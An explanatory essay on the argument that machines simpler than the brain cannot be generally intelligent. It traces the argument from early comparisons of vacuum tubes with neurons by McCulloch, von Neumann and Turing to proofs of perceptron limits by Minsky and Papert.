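# Neural complexity as a test of general intelligence in machines

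## What the argument from neural complexity says

People who make the argument from neural complexity judge what a machine can do by how it is built. They reason that because the machine is much simpler than a brain, it is not generally intelligent. People have reasoned this way since the first electronic computers, and they still do about today's neural networks. In *Mind or AI*, an opinion piece for the Pakistani newspaper *The Express Tribune*, Shahzad (2025) compared the structures of brains and AI systems to address whether humans will one day build a machine more capable than the human mind. Shahzad described the brain as a "massively parallel, self-organising biological system" of about 86 billion neurons, which each have thousands of connections and can all work at the same time, and artificial neural networks as "simplified mathematical models with rigid architectures". Shahzad concluded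 that no part of an AI system understands, recognises or feels anything.

Written out in full, an argument of this type runs as follows:

1. A human brain has a great deal of structural complexity: it has very many parts, they connect in intricate ways, and each part is itself elaborate.
2. The machine in question has far less structural complexity.
3. Nothing with far less structural complexity than a human brain is generally intelligent.
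4. Therefore the machine is not generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone disputes that the brain is complex. Whether the machine is simpler depends on what one counts, and the comparison works only if one counts the same thing on both sides. Shahzad did not quite do this. After crediting the brain with its billions of neurons, Shahzad complained that computers must work through "trillions of nodes and parameters" to recognise a cat, when a child only has to hear the word from its mother. This treats a large number of parts as a merit in the brain but a fault in the computer. The cat example does illustrate a real point about how much experience a learner needs, but that point does not depend on counting neurons.

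Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Many people accept that brains are far more intricate than machines but do not think this settles the question. Psychiatric Times' *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (2026) set much the same figures for the brain beside a description of chatbots, and ended by predicting that AI may pass a barrier that the human brain, "bound by its tissue", cannot. The researchers in MIT McGovern Institute's *Smart bots* (2023) took a middle position, that a language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next) cannot replicate the brain's information processing but could still have a different sort of intelligence.

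### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

As it stands, premise 3 makes complexity a necessary condition of general intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give an uncompromising version in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they hold that artificial general intelligence cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model or emulate the complex human neurocognitive system. One generally intelligent thing much simpler than a human brain would be enough to refute premise 3. A defender would then have to give up the premise or deny that the thing is intelligent, whatever it does.

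Complexity could also be a sufficient condition, so that anything with enough of it would be generally intelligent. Optimists about AI are more likely to believe this than sceptics are. Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI* describes the reasoning that artificial networks will rival the brain once they reach a few hundred trillion connections, but rejects it for reducing the brain's biology to a single dimension. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes a different objection from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Counting one adjustable number in a model as one connection in a cat's brain, LeCun put the largest language models of the GPT-4 period at about the size of that brain, and asked why they were not as smart as a cat. Models have become far more capable since, so the remark is a poor guide to what they can do now, but its logic is still good. If two systems have equal counts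 and unequal abilities, the count does not guarantee the ability. This does not refute the claim that complexity is necessary, since a brain-sized count might be required and still not be enough.

The most modest option is to treat complexity as evidence, so that a low count of a machine's parts makes general intelligence less likely without ruling it out. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely complexity correlates with ability in systems whose ability we already know, and on how much the machine resembles those systems. It also depends on what else we know about the machine. Its structure may be the best evidence available before anyone has tested it, but after thousands of varied tests, its behaviour will usually be much more informative than a count of its parts.

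People often switch between these roles without noticing. In early July 2026, Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reported that Israeli and Dutch researchers had found single human neurons capable of more complex computations than those of other mammals, and that this may help explain abilities such as language and problem-solving. This is a tentative claim about evidence. Later that month, 央证公开课 (2026) presented single-neuron research from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in a post on the Chinese portal Sina titled *AI终于知道自己很难超人类了* (roughly, "AI finally knows it can hardly surpass humans"). The title's claim follows only if elaborate neurons are a necessary condition for matching human ability. But the complexity of human neurons does not rule out getting the same abilities from a larger number of simpler units.

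### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and, under the right conditions, sends out an electrical pulse. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical. The artificial neuron dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not (*AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). They were trying to describe the nervous system, but their model became the basis for artificial neural networks.

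The artificial neurons in current use are still very simple. Each one multiplies every input by a "weight", adds up the results and a "bias", and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its output. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training consists of repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its error and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error. An artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 parameters, made up of 1,000 connection weights and one bias. IDM's *We’re told AI neural networks ‘learn’ the way humans do* explains that a single number represents the strength of each connection, which is why people often compare parameters with synapses.

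The comparison between artificial and biological neurons is loose. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* notes that an artificial neuron's output depends only on its present inputs, whereas a biological neuron's voltage and firing rate also depend on its recent inputs. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The neuron that wanted to be god* goes further and says the "original sin" of AI was to accept the McCulloch-Pitts neuron as a faithful picture of the real one. That would be a serious error in a project to copy the brain, but premise 3 leaves open whether it matters to a project that aims at general intelligence by any available means.

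The usual estimate for the human brain is about 86 billion neurons, although some sources still use the rounder figure of 100 billion. Synapse totals are much less certain, because nobody has counted synapses across a whole brain and every total comes from multiplying. The Royal Society of Biology multiplies 86 billion neurons by about 7,000 connections each and gets around 600 trillion. Psychiatric Times gives "several hundred trillion", and The Algorithmic Bridge gives about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion).

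Other estimates extrapolate from one cubic millimetre of human brain, in which scientists found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, figures that Tanglao (2025) quotes from an essay by Django Beatty. If the sample is a millionth of the brain, the whole brain contains 150 trillion synapses. A forum user, throwup238, instead multiplied the number of synapses per cell by 100 billion neurons and got 260 trillion. Neither estimate is reliable, because the cells in the sample are not all neurons, and most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed region at the back of the head that a sample of cortex does not represent. About the most one can say with confidence is "100 trillion or more", and the estimates above differ by a factor of nearly seven. A machine within that range would exceed some estimates of the brain's complexity and fall short of others.

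### What "complexity" may mean

So far "complexity" has mostly meant a count, but people who make the argument have at least five things in mind:

- The number of parts is how many neurons, or artificial neurons, a system has.
- The number of connections is how many synapses it has or, in an artificial network, roughly how many parameters.
- The elaborateness of each part is how much a single neuron or synapse does by itself, which is what the columnist in ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* stresses in writing that each neuron "performs the work of a whole network".
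- Description length is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces an object or a behaviour.
- The pattern of interaction is the way activity in some parts affects activity in others, and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels on this basis and not by size.

A system can score high on one measure of neural complexity and low on another. Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent not* describes a quarrel over a brain simulation that Dharmendra Modha built at IBM, with about as many neurons as a cat's brain and roughly the same architecture. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist running a rival project with far more detailed neurons, said that Modha's program was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". Both descriptions can be true, because Modha's figure is the number of neurons and Markram's complaint is about how detailed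 each one is. The number of parts also depends on which kinds are counted. Galois, a software research company, notes that neural networks have nothing corresponding to glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, which increasingly appear to take part in learning.

Description length is the easiest of the five to get wrong. Beatty's essay emphasizes that the map of that cubic millimetre took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and Tanglao repeats this under the heading that we lack the mathematics to build real artificial general intelligence. But 1.4 petabytes is the size of the image, and a sharper microscope would have produced a larger file from the same tissue. The length of the shortest program that could reproduce what the tissue does cannot be inferred from the size of the image.

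### What counts as general intelligence

General intelligence here means the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers do not agree on a much more precise definition. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found little consensus in neuroscience, cognitive science or education about what intelligence is. They proposed that people who evaluate AI drop the idea that intelligence is a hidden trait and measure how broadly and reliably a system performs.

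The best-known formal definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, also centers on breadth. It condenses some 70 earlier definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". François Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills from little experience. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, combines the two, defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information.

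The choice of definition affects how a machine is judged. A machine that can do almost anything, but only after seeing millions of examples, does well on breadth and badly on efficiency, and Shahzad's complaint about the cat is essentially about efficiency. Neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor Chollet's mentions neurons or connections, so a simple machine with the right abilities would qualify under either. A link between complexity and general intelligence therefore has to come from evidence or theory.

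(Consciousness is a separate subject. When the philosopher Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that the brain's signalling is "too chemically complex" to reduce to binary logic, the main target is the idea that silicon could be conscious. A system might conceivably be able to do a great many things without being conscious of any of them.)

### Four conditions for a fair criterion

For the cases that follow, the four conditions below are a working test of when someone may fairly use complexity to deny that a machine is generally intelligent. They do not come from the literature, and readers may want to adjust them.

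1. The criterion applies alike to people, animals and machines. If too few connections disqualify a computer, they also disqualify an animal with as few, however cleverly it behaves.
2. Whoever uses the criterion fixes it before the results are known. Someone who names the number of connections as the test, and turns to the elaborateness of neurons only once a machine has enough connections, has not shown that the machine fails.
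3. A mechanism or a body of evidence ties the criterion to ability. It is not enough that human brains have the feature, because they have a great many features.
4. A machine could in principle meet the criterion. Otherwise the verdict was settled before anybody examined a machine.

Bakshi faces the difficulty behind the third condition, which is that humans are the only agreed instance of general intelligence, so it is hard to distinguish what any general intelligence needs from what ours happens to have. Bakshi therefore keeps a requirement only if a system without it would fall short in some substantial class of domains. Applying this test to synapses means showing which tasks a system with fewer of them could not do, and why.

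The second condition needs some care, because a sceptic who learns that counting connections was a crude measure may reasonably look for a better one. But the new measure needs support from cases other than the one that cast doubt on the old measure.

Some sceptics will find the fourth condition loaded, because if only living tissue can be intelligent, the correct criterion would be one that no machine could meet. Intelligence may require living tissue, but sceptics need a separate argument for that, because showing that a machine has fewer parts than a brain does not establish it.

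## The first electronic computers compared with brains, 1947 to 1951

The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes as switches. A nerve cell also behaves somewhat like a switch, because it sends out either a full pulse or none. People therefore compared computers with brains by counting the switches in each. Warren McCulloch, who had proposed the artificial neuron with Walter Pitts, made this comparison at a New York meeting of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers. According to Time, McCulloch described neurons as small electrical relays and said that a big calculator with 10,000 tubes had no more "intelligence" than a primitive flatworm with about as many nerve cells. The magazine put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at about 10 billion.

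The count shows only that the calculator had about as many relays as a flatworm. Comparing their intelligence on this basis assumes that intelligence depends on the number of relays, and the article gives no reason to think so. The sentence is the magazine's paraphrase, with "intelligence" in quotation marks, so McCulloch may have meant only that the counts were equal. As Time printed it, however, the remark is an argument from neural complexity alone, though it does at least apply the same standard to the worm and the machine.

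### Switches and binary digits

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann compared the number of switches in computers with the number of neurons in the central nervous system. ENIAC, a US Army computer, and another machine at IBM each had about 20,000 switches, and he took 10,000 as the right order of magnitude for computers in general. The central nervous system had about 10 billion neurons, which made it "at least a million times larger" than the largest machine. His figures give a factor of 500,000 for ENIAC, but he was working in powers of ten and did not trust the neuron count to be more precise than that. The present estimate of 86 billion neurons would make the factor 4.3 million.

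Measured by their number of switches, however, computers were about to become simpler just as their memories were about to become much larger. Von Neumann expected the next computers to have only 2,000 to 6,000 switches, because their designers were treating memory differently. ENIAC could hold twenty ten-digit numbers, or about 700 binary digits (zeros and ones). In Britain, the mathematician Alan Turing was designing a computer called the ACE. His 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* gave its planned memory as about 200,000 binary digits, nearly 300 times ENIAC's, stored as pulses of sound in 200 tubes of mercury. Turing thought this was "probably comparable with the memory capacity of a minnow", but did not explain how he had estimated a minnow's memory. He put the human brain's memory at about 10 billion digits.

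| Comparison | Machine | Human brain | Brain divided by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch in Time: tubes and neurons | 10,000 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| Von Neumann, ENIAC: switches and neurons | 20,000 | 10 billion | 500,000 |
| Von Neumann, the next computers: switches and neurons | 2,000 to 6,000 | 10 billion | 1.7 to 5 million |
| Turing, the ACE: binary digits of memory | 200,000 | 10 billion | 50,000 |

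Von Neumann estimated that a tube in a working computer was about 2,000 times as fast as a neuron. A million-fold gap in the number of switches therefore shrinks to about 500-fold if one counts switching operations per second instead. Nobody had a theory of what intelligence requires, so nobody could tell which ratio was relevant to it.

Neither von Neumann nor Turing concluded from the ratios that machines could never think. Von Neumann asked why computers were so small, and traced much of the answer to materials. The critical gap inside a tube was about a millimetre wide, while the corresponding part of a neuron, its membrane, was about a thousandth of that, a billionfold difference in volume. Tubes and relays also failed too often to build very large machines from them. These were limits of 1948 engineering. Manufacturers now sell processor chips with more transistors than a brain has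 neurons, but such a chip does nothing useful without a program.

His other reason was that nobody had a proper mathematical theory of automata (self-operating machines), and he doubted that people could build much more complex automata without one.

### Von Neumann's threshold of complication

Von Neumann suspected that a large enough difference in complexity might amount to a difference in kind. His example was reproduction, in which living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated organisms from simpler ones. Yet it seems that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry out the description, and so must always be more complicated than what it builds.

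To show that machines could do the same, he imagined an automaton in a reservoir full of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds, and assembled it in stages:

1. Automaton A reads a set of instructions and builds whatever machine they describe.
2. Automaton B copies any set of instructions.
3. A control mechanism, C, first has A build the machine, then has B copy the instructions, and finally puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
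4. A, B and C together form a machine, D. Somebody writes instructions that describe D and inserts them into it, and the result is E.

E reproduces when A follows the instructions to build a new D, B copies the instructions, and C inserts the copy into the new D, which makes a second E. The instructions do not have to describe themselves, because B copies them without interpreting them. If they also describe another machine, F, the automaton builds an F each time it reproduces. Von Neumann compared the instructions to genes, and a change in the part that describes F to a mutation that the organism survives.

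Von Neumann concluded that automata below a minimum level of complication can build only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equals or even "higher entities". The lecture gives good reason to believe the claim about automata above the threshold, since it outlines how a self-reproducing automaton would work. However, an automaton can build something larger than itself only if somebody supplies correspondingly larger instructions. The claim about automata below the threshold is more of a conjecture, and von Neumann said only that it was "probably" so. He did not work out where the threshold lies, and he acknowledged that nobody had clearly formulated the concept of complication.

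E need only make copies of itself, so none of this is about intelligence. A bacterium can reproduce and ENIAC could not, but that hardly makes the bacterium a better candidate for general intelligence. Still, intelligence might, by analogy, also appear only above some level of complexity. Turing made a similar analogy in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In a small atomic pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. Similarly, an idea presented to most human minds leads to less than one further idea on average, but in a few minds it leads to a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in this sense. He did not claim to have shown that it could, and described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

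Von Neumann's lecture also gives an early reply to the argument from neural complexity. He said people had often claimed that the nervous system's functions were too complicated for any ordinary mechanism. But McCulloch and Pitts had proved that a finite network of their very simple neurons can, in principle, produce any behaviour that one can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

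But the theorem does not limit how many simple parts the network needs. In the discussion after the lecture, von Neumann said he suspected that a network designed from a description of everything the brain visibly does would be much larger than the brain, and might not fit into the universe. He was also unsure that every ability has a manageable description. People recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or with only shading and no outline, and a list of everything that counts as a triangle would be very long and leave borderline cases unclear. The simplest description of visual analogy in general might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If so, a machine with simple parts could still need a great many of them, and the theorem would not refute an argument based on the number of parts.

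### Turing on memory and size

Turing agreed with the sceptics that existing machines were too small. In the 1947 lecture, he said that computers would need much larger memories before they could show "any sort of genuine intelligence", and he considered memory more fundamental than speed. A machine with a memory of *m* binary digits can be in 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states. Its response to an input depends on its state, so a machine with very little memory cannot take much of its past into account or store instructions for many different tasks. In 1950 he put this more strongly, writing that the objection that a machine cannot have much diversity of behaviour is just another way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity.

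One of his own examples suggests that this is a little too strong. Turing had written a program for the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. The program had a short description, but it could give an enormous number of different answers, and its behaviour would look complicated to an outsider. It could still do only one thing. Memory more plausibly limits how many kinds of task a machine can handle than how varied its output looks.

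His estimates of how much memory was enough were mostly guesses:

- For real progress on a limited subject such as chess, Turing hoped in 1947 that a few million digits might do.
- For the whole brain, he reported estimates from 10 billion to a million billion digits in 1950, and inclined to the lower ones. He thought that most of this held visual impressions and that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction.
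- For the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, Turing would have been surprised if a machine needed more than a billion digits. This was half of what he estimated for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

Turing thought storage capacity was the most important respect in which to compare machines with brains, but he expected a machine to need at most a tenth of the brain's. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with a billion binary digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes. By 2000 ordinary home computers had more than that amount, which is 125 megabytes, but no program could yet play the game so well. This counts against the idea that enough memory is sufficient, which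 Turing had not claimed. He had written that the problem was mainly one of programming.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Turing distinguished a machine's size from its complexity, two things that the argument from neural complexity usually treats as one. He said that imitating a brain would probably require a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, unless engineers found better ways to store information, but not a more complicated one. A digital computer is universal, which means that with enough memory and time it can imitate any other machine whose behaviour one can calculate. Imitating a more complicated machine requires a more complicated program, but the computer only has to be big enough to hold it. Turing compared this with two men writing their autobiographies. The one with the more eventful life needs more paper and has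 more trouble deciding what to write, but he does not need a more complicated kind of paper.

A serious objection to counting tubes is that two computers with identical circuits can differ enormously in what they do if one has a much more elaborate program. Much of the complexity of von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton is likewise in its instructions. A comparison between a computer and a brain therefore has to count what is in the memory as well as the circuits. Later comparisons of an artificial network's parameters with synapses do include what the machine has learned.

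*Can Digital Computers Think?* states several of the assumptions behind the universality argument. One is that the brain is a kind of machine whose behaviour could in principle be predicted by calculation. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made such prediction impossible even in theory. The size estimate, "at least" a hundred times an existing machine, was also very rough. If Turing meant a machine with the 165,000 digits he had given for the Manchester computer a year earlier, the minimum would be 16.5 million digits, about a sixtieth of what he allowed for the imitation game.

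The difficulty Turing took most seriously was that nobody knew what program to write. In 1950 he calculated that sixty people, each working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, would need fifty years to write a billion digits by hand. He preferred to build something like a child's mind and teach it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If that was right, the initial design could be fairly simple even if the adult mind was not.

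Turing had already experimented with this idea in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He described the infant cortex as a largely unorganised machine that training organises, and thought a fairly simple set of genes might be enough to produce it. On paper, he used "pleasure" and "pain" signals to turn an unorganised machine into a universal computer, but only after giving it a systematic external memory. The method disappointed him because he first had to watch the machine through thousands of steps to work out its internal arrangement, which is not how children are taught. The experiment was little evidence that a simple learner could acquire general intelligence.

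### Why people did not believe in thinking machines

Turing thought that most claims that a machine could never do a particular thing were generalisations from familiar machines. People had seen thousands of machines, each made for a very limited purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concluded that all machines must be like this. He had said much the same in 1947, when he explained that "acting like a machine" had come to mean a lack of adaptability because past machines had very little storage. In *Intelligent Machinery* he listed the limited character of earlier machinery among the reasons for disbelief in machine intelligence, alongside religious belief and people's unwillingness to accept that mankind could have intellectual rivals.

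Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false. Turing's better point was that the sample was unrepresentative, because the machines people had met were nearly all small and people could learn little from them about large ones. He compared the sceptic to an English child who has heard only English, decides that everybody speaks it, and thinks it silly to learn French. This point also reconciles his two positions. A sceptic in 1950 was probably right to say that the Manchester computer was too small to be generally intelligent, but one who said the same of all possible computers was extrapolating from machines with fewer than 200,000 digits of storage to machines with billions.

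Turing also noticed that when people said a machine could not do something, explaining how it might do it rarely changed their minds. They tended to find the method, whatever it was, "really rather base". He had remarked in 1948 that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on the observer. If people discount an ability once they understand its mechanism, no machine they understand can satisfy them, however complex it is. Turing gave no evidence of how common this reaction was, but he cited an example from a lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson.

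### Jefferson's oration and Turing's reply

Jefferson, a brain surgeon, gave the Lister Oration in 1949 under the title "The Mind of Mechanical Man". *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* presents the lecture as a public protest against the prospect of artificial intelligence. Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* credits the lecture with prompting Turing to write *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

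In the passage Turing quoted there, Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves (tubes) fused, or misery at its mistakes, though it might artificially signal such feelings, which he called "an easy contrivance".

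The passage doesn't mention how many cells a brain has or how they connect. A machine with 10 billion tubes would fail Jefferson's test if it felt nothing. Only the phrase "an easy contrivance" concerns simplicity, and Turing referred his readers to it when he wrote about "base" methods. Jefferson made a similar distinction in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes of an October 1949 seminar in Manchester in which he and Turing both took part. He would admit that the respiratory system was mechanical, but not that "Mind" was. Nerve cells control breathing as well as thinking, so this too was a distinction between kinds of activity. These statements are about feeling and mind, and only marginally about complexity.

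Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, but we normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could sustain such answers.

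This is a strong reply about intelligence, because it applies the same standard to machines as to people, and because a long, searching examination is hard to pass by playing back stored phrases. It is weaker as a reply about feeling. We believe that other people have feelings partly because they converse well, but also because they have bodies and brains like ours, which a computer does not have. A comparison of structures is therefore relevant evidence about feeling, even if it does not settle the matter. Turing granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but did not think that anyone had to solve it before asking whether a machine could do well in the imitation game.

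### Grey Walter's tortoises

While others discussed how many parts a thinking machine would need, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suspected that the brain's functions come less from the number of its neurons than from "the richness of their interconnections". According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, this idea led him to build two mobile robots, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949, each with only two vacuum tubes for a nervous system. *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator* connects these "tortoises" with his more specific hypothesis that the brain continually scans its surroundings, much as a television scans a picture.

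The robots explored, avoided obstacles, moved towards light or moved away from it, depending on how Walter connected the two tubes to the sensors and motors. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which Elsie headed for a lamp, met an obstacle, steered round it without responding to the lamp, and then turned back to the light. Close to the lamp, attraction and avoidance combined to make the robot circle it.

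Someone who watched the tortoises without knowing the circuit could easily have guessed that they had a much larger nervous system. They therefore showed that behaviour can look purposeful and fairly varied even when the mechanism behind it is tiny, partly because the lamp and the obstacles supply much of the variety. But the four behaviours were all ways of steering, and a robot that can only steer is far from general intelligence. The robots also barely tested Walter's idea about interconnections, because their two cells allowed only two possible one-way connections, whereas ten cells would allow ninety.

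The tortoises are more useful as a check on the flatworm comparison. A flatworm also steers by light, but it has thousands of nerve cells and can find food and mates as well. ENIAC had more switches than McCulloch's flatworm had neurons, and it could multiply ten-digit numbers but could not steer toward a light. Ranked by number of switches or neurons, ENIAC comes first, the worm second and the tortoise a distant third. Nobody could tell from that ranking alone which of them could do arithmetic and which could go round an obstacle.

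## Perceptrons and transformers: limits proved from structure

Sometimes a machine's structure is enough to prove that it cannot do a particular task. Such a proof does not require comparing the machine with a brain or guessing how much complexity the task needs. The best-known early proofs concern the perceptron, an artificial neural network that learns to sort images. More recent ones concern transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

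### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, intended the perceptron both as a machine and as a model of the brain. In Rosenblatt's (1958) design, sensory points respond to light and pass signals through random connections to "association units", which drive a response unit. Half of the association units favour one response, say "square", and half favour the other, "circle". To train the machine, the experimenter shows it a square and forces the response "square", which strengthens the active units that favour this response. A new square tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the machine usually responds correctly.

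Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly identify 92% of figures it had been shown before and 85% of new ones. With more units, both rates would approach 100%. He noted that this took an "amazingly small number of units" compared with the brain. This reverses the argument from neural complexity, because he counted the machine's simplicity in its favour.

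Rosenblatt announced a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and thought that its successors might translate speech, write abstracts of library material and describe new environments on space flights. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the New York Times headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The evidence at that point was a mathematical theory and some simulations on an IBM computer.

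*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows from Rosenblatt's later writings that he was frank about the perceptron's weaknesses. A simple perceptron measured similarity by overlap, so a square on the left of its visual field had nothing in common with a square on the right. But Rosenblatt had also proved that if any setting of the adjustable weights solves a task, the training procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. The proof left open which tasks have such a setting.

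### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the function "one or the other, but not both". Suppose that a single artificial neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. It fires if the weighted total exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

- With both inputs off it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ *t*.
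- With only the first input on it must fire, so *w*<sub>1</sub> > *t*.
- With only the second input on it must fire, so *w*<sub>2</sub> > *t*.
- With both inputs on it must stay silent, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *t*.

If each weight exceeds *t*, their sum exceeds 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum also exceeds *t*. But the last inequality requires the sum to be at most *t*. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

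Adding one more unit solves the problem. Olazaran describes a network in which a "hidden" unit, which is neither an input nor the output, fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, with a weight of 1 on each input and −2 on the hidden unit.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
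| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The two networks are almost equally simple by any count of parts, and both are tiny compared with a brain. Only one can compute the function, because their units are connected differently.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked what perceptrons could compute in principle. They published early results in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and a full treatment in *Perceptrons* (1969), a book about what they called "the simplest learning machines".

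Minsky and Papert's perceptron takes as input a grid of black and white squares. Each association unit connects to some of the squares and may compute any function of them. A single output unit adds up the weighted signals from the association units and compares the total with a threshold. Training changes only these weights. If association units could connect to the whole grid, the perceptron could compute any yes-or-no function of the grid, because it could have a separate unit for every possible picture. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted the connections. They defined the *order* of a task as the smallest *k* for which a perceptron can do the task with association units that each connect to at most *k* squares.

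In the Mark I, the machine that Rosenblatt's group built, an association unit could have up to 40 connections, according to Olazaran. Such a unit can do the job of the hidden unit in the table, so exclusive-or did not limit Rosenblatt's machines. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* instead equate his perceptron with order 1, which would rule out exclusive-or because it has order 2.

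The theorem about parity was a more serious limit. Parity is the question of whether the number of black squares is odd, and its order is the number of squares in the whole grid. The proof has four steps:

1. Several simpler units, which each fire only when a particular group of squares is entirely black, can replace any association unit without raising the order.
2. Rearranging the black squares does not change their number, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements and still have a machine that works. The total at the output unit then depends only on *n*, the number of black squares.
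3. This total is a polynomial in *n*, and its degree is no higher than the largest number of squares that any unit connects to.
4. The total has to cross the threshold each time *n* goes up by one, and a polynomial can cross a fixed level only as many times as its degree.

The Mark I had 400 light sensors, so to compute parity at least one association unit would have needed all 400 connections.

No fixed order is enough to decide connectedness, which is whether the black squares form a single piece, on grids of every size. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) goes through a proof that the required order grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of squares. Minsky and Papert wrote that some units would have to connect to "many hundreds of points" for a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose opposite edges join.

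They also studied perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small area, and their proof is essentially the exclusive-or argument again. It uses a long figure in two separate pieces. A change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a change at the right end, but both changes together leave two pieces again. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the changes on the total add up. Each change alone must raise the total from below the threshold to above it, so both together raise it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly reports that the figure is connected.

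These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights, whose association units each connect to a limited number of squares or cover a limited area. Parity is easy to compute without those limits. A formula in the 1967 paper leads to a network with 400 hidden units for a grid of 400 squares. The first unit fires if at least one square is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 1 when the number of black squares is odd and 0 when it is even. Minsky and Papert wrote that connectedness would still need an exponential number of units in a two-layer machine of this type.

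A perceptron with millions of units that each cover a small area cannot test connectedness, but a very small machine can if it works one step at a time. Minsky and Papert showed that a Turing machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, needs only slightly more than 2 log<sub>2</sub> *N* squares of tape for a grid of *N* squares. For a grid of a million squares, that is about 40 squares of tape.

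### How people read the theorems

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers of adjustable weights, and it called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. According to Olazaran, people usually took the book as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing, which its theorems did not show.

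Neural network researchers already knew that hidden units would help. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single layer and suggested adding more layers. But nobody knew how to train networks with hidden units, because when one gives a wrong answer, it is not obvious which of its many weights to change. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Widrow's group and another at the Stanford Research Institute had both moved to other work by the mid-1960s, so the book cannot have been the main reason they stopped.

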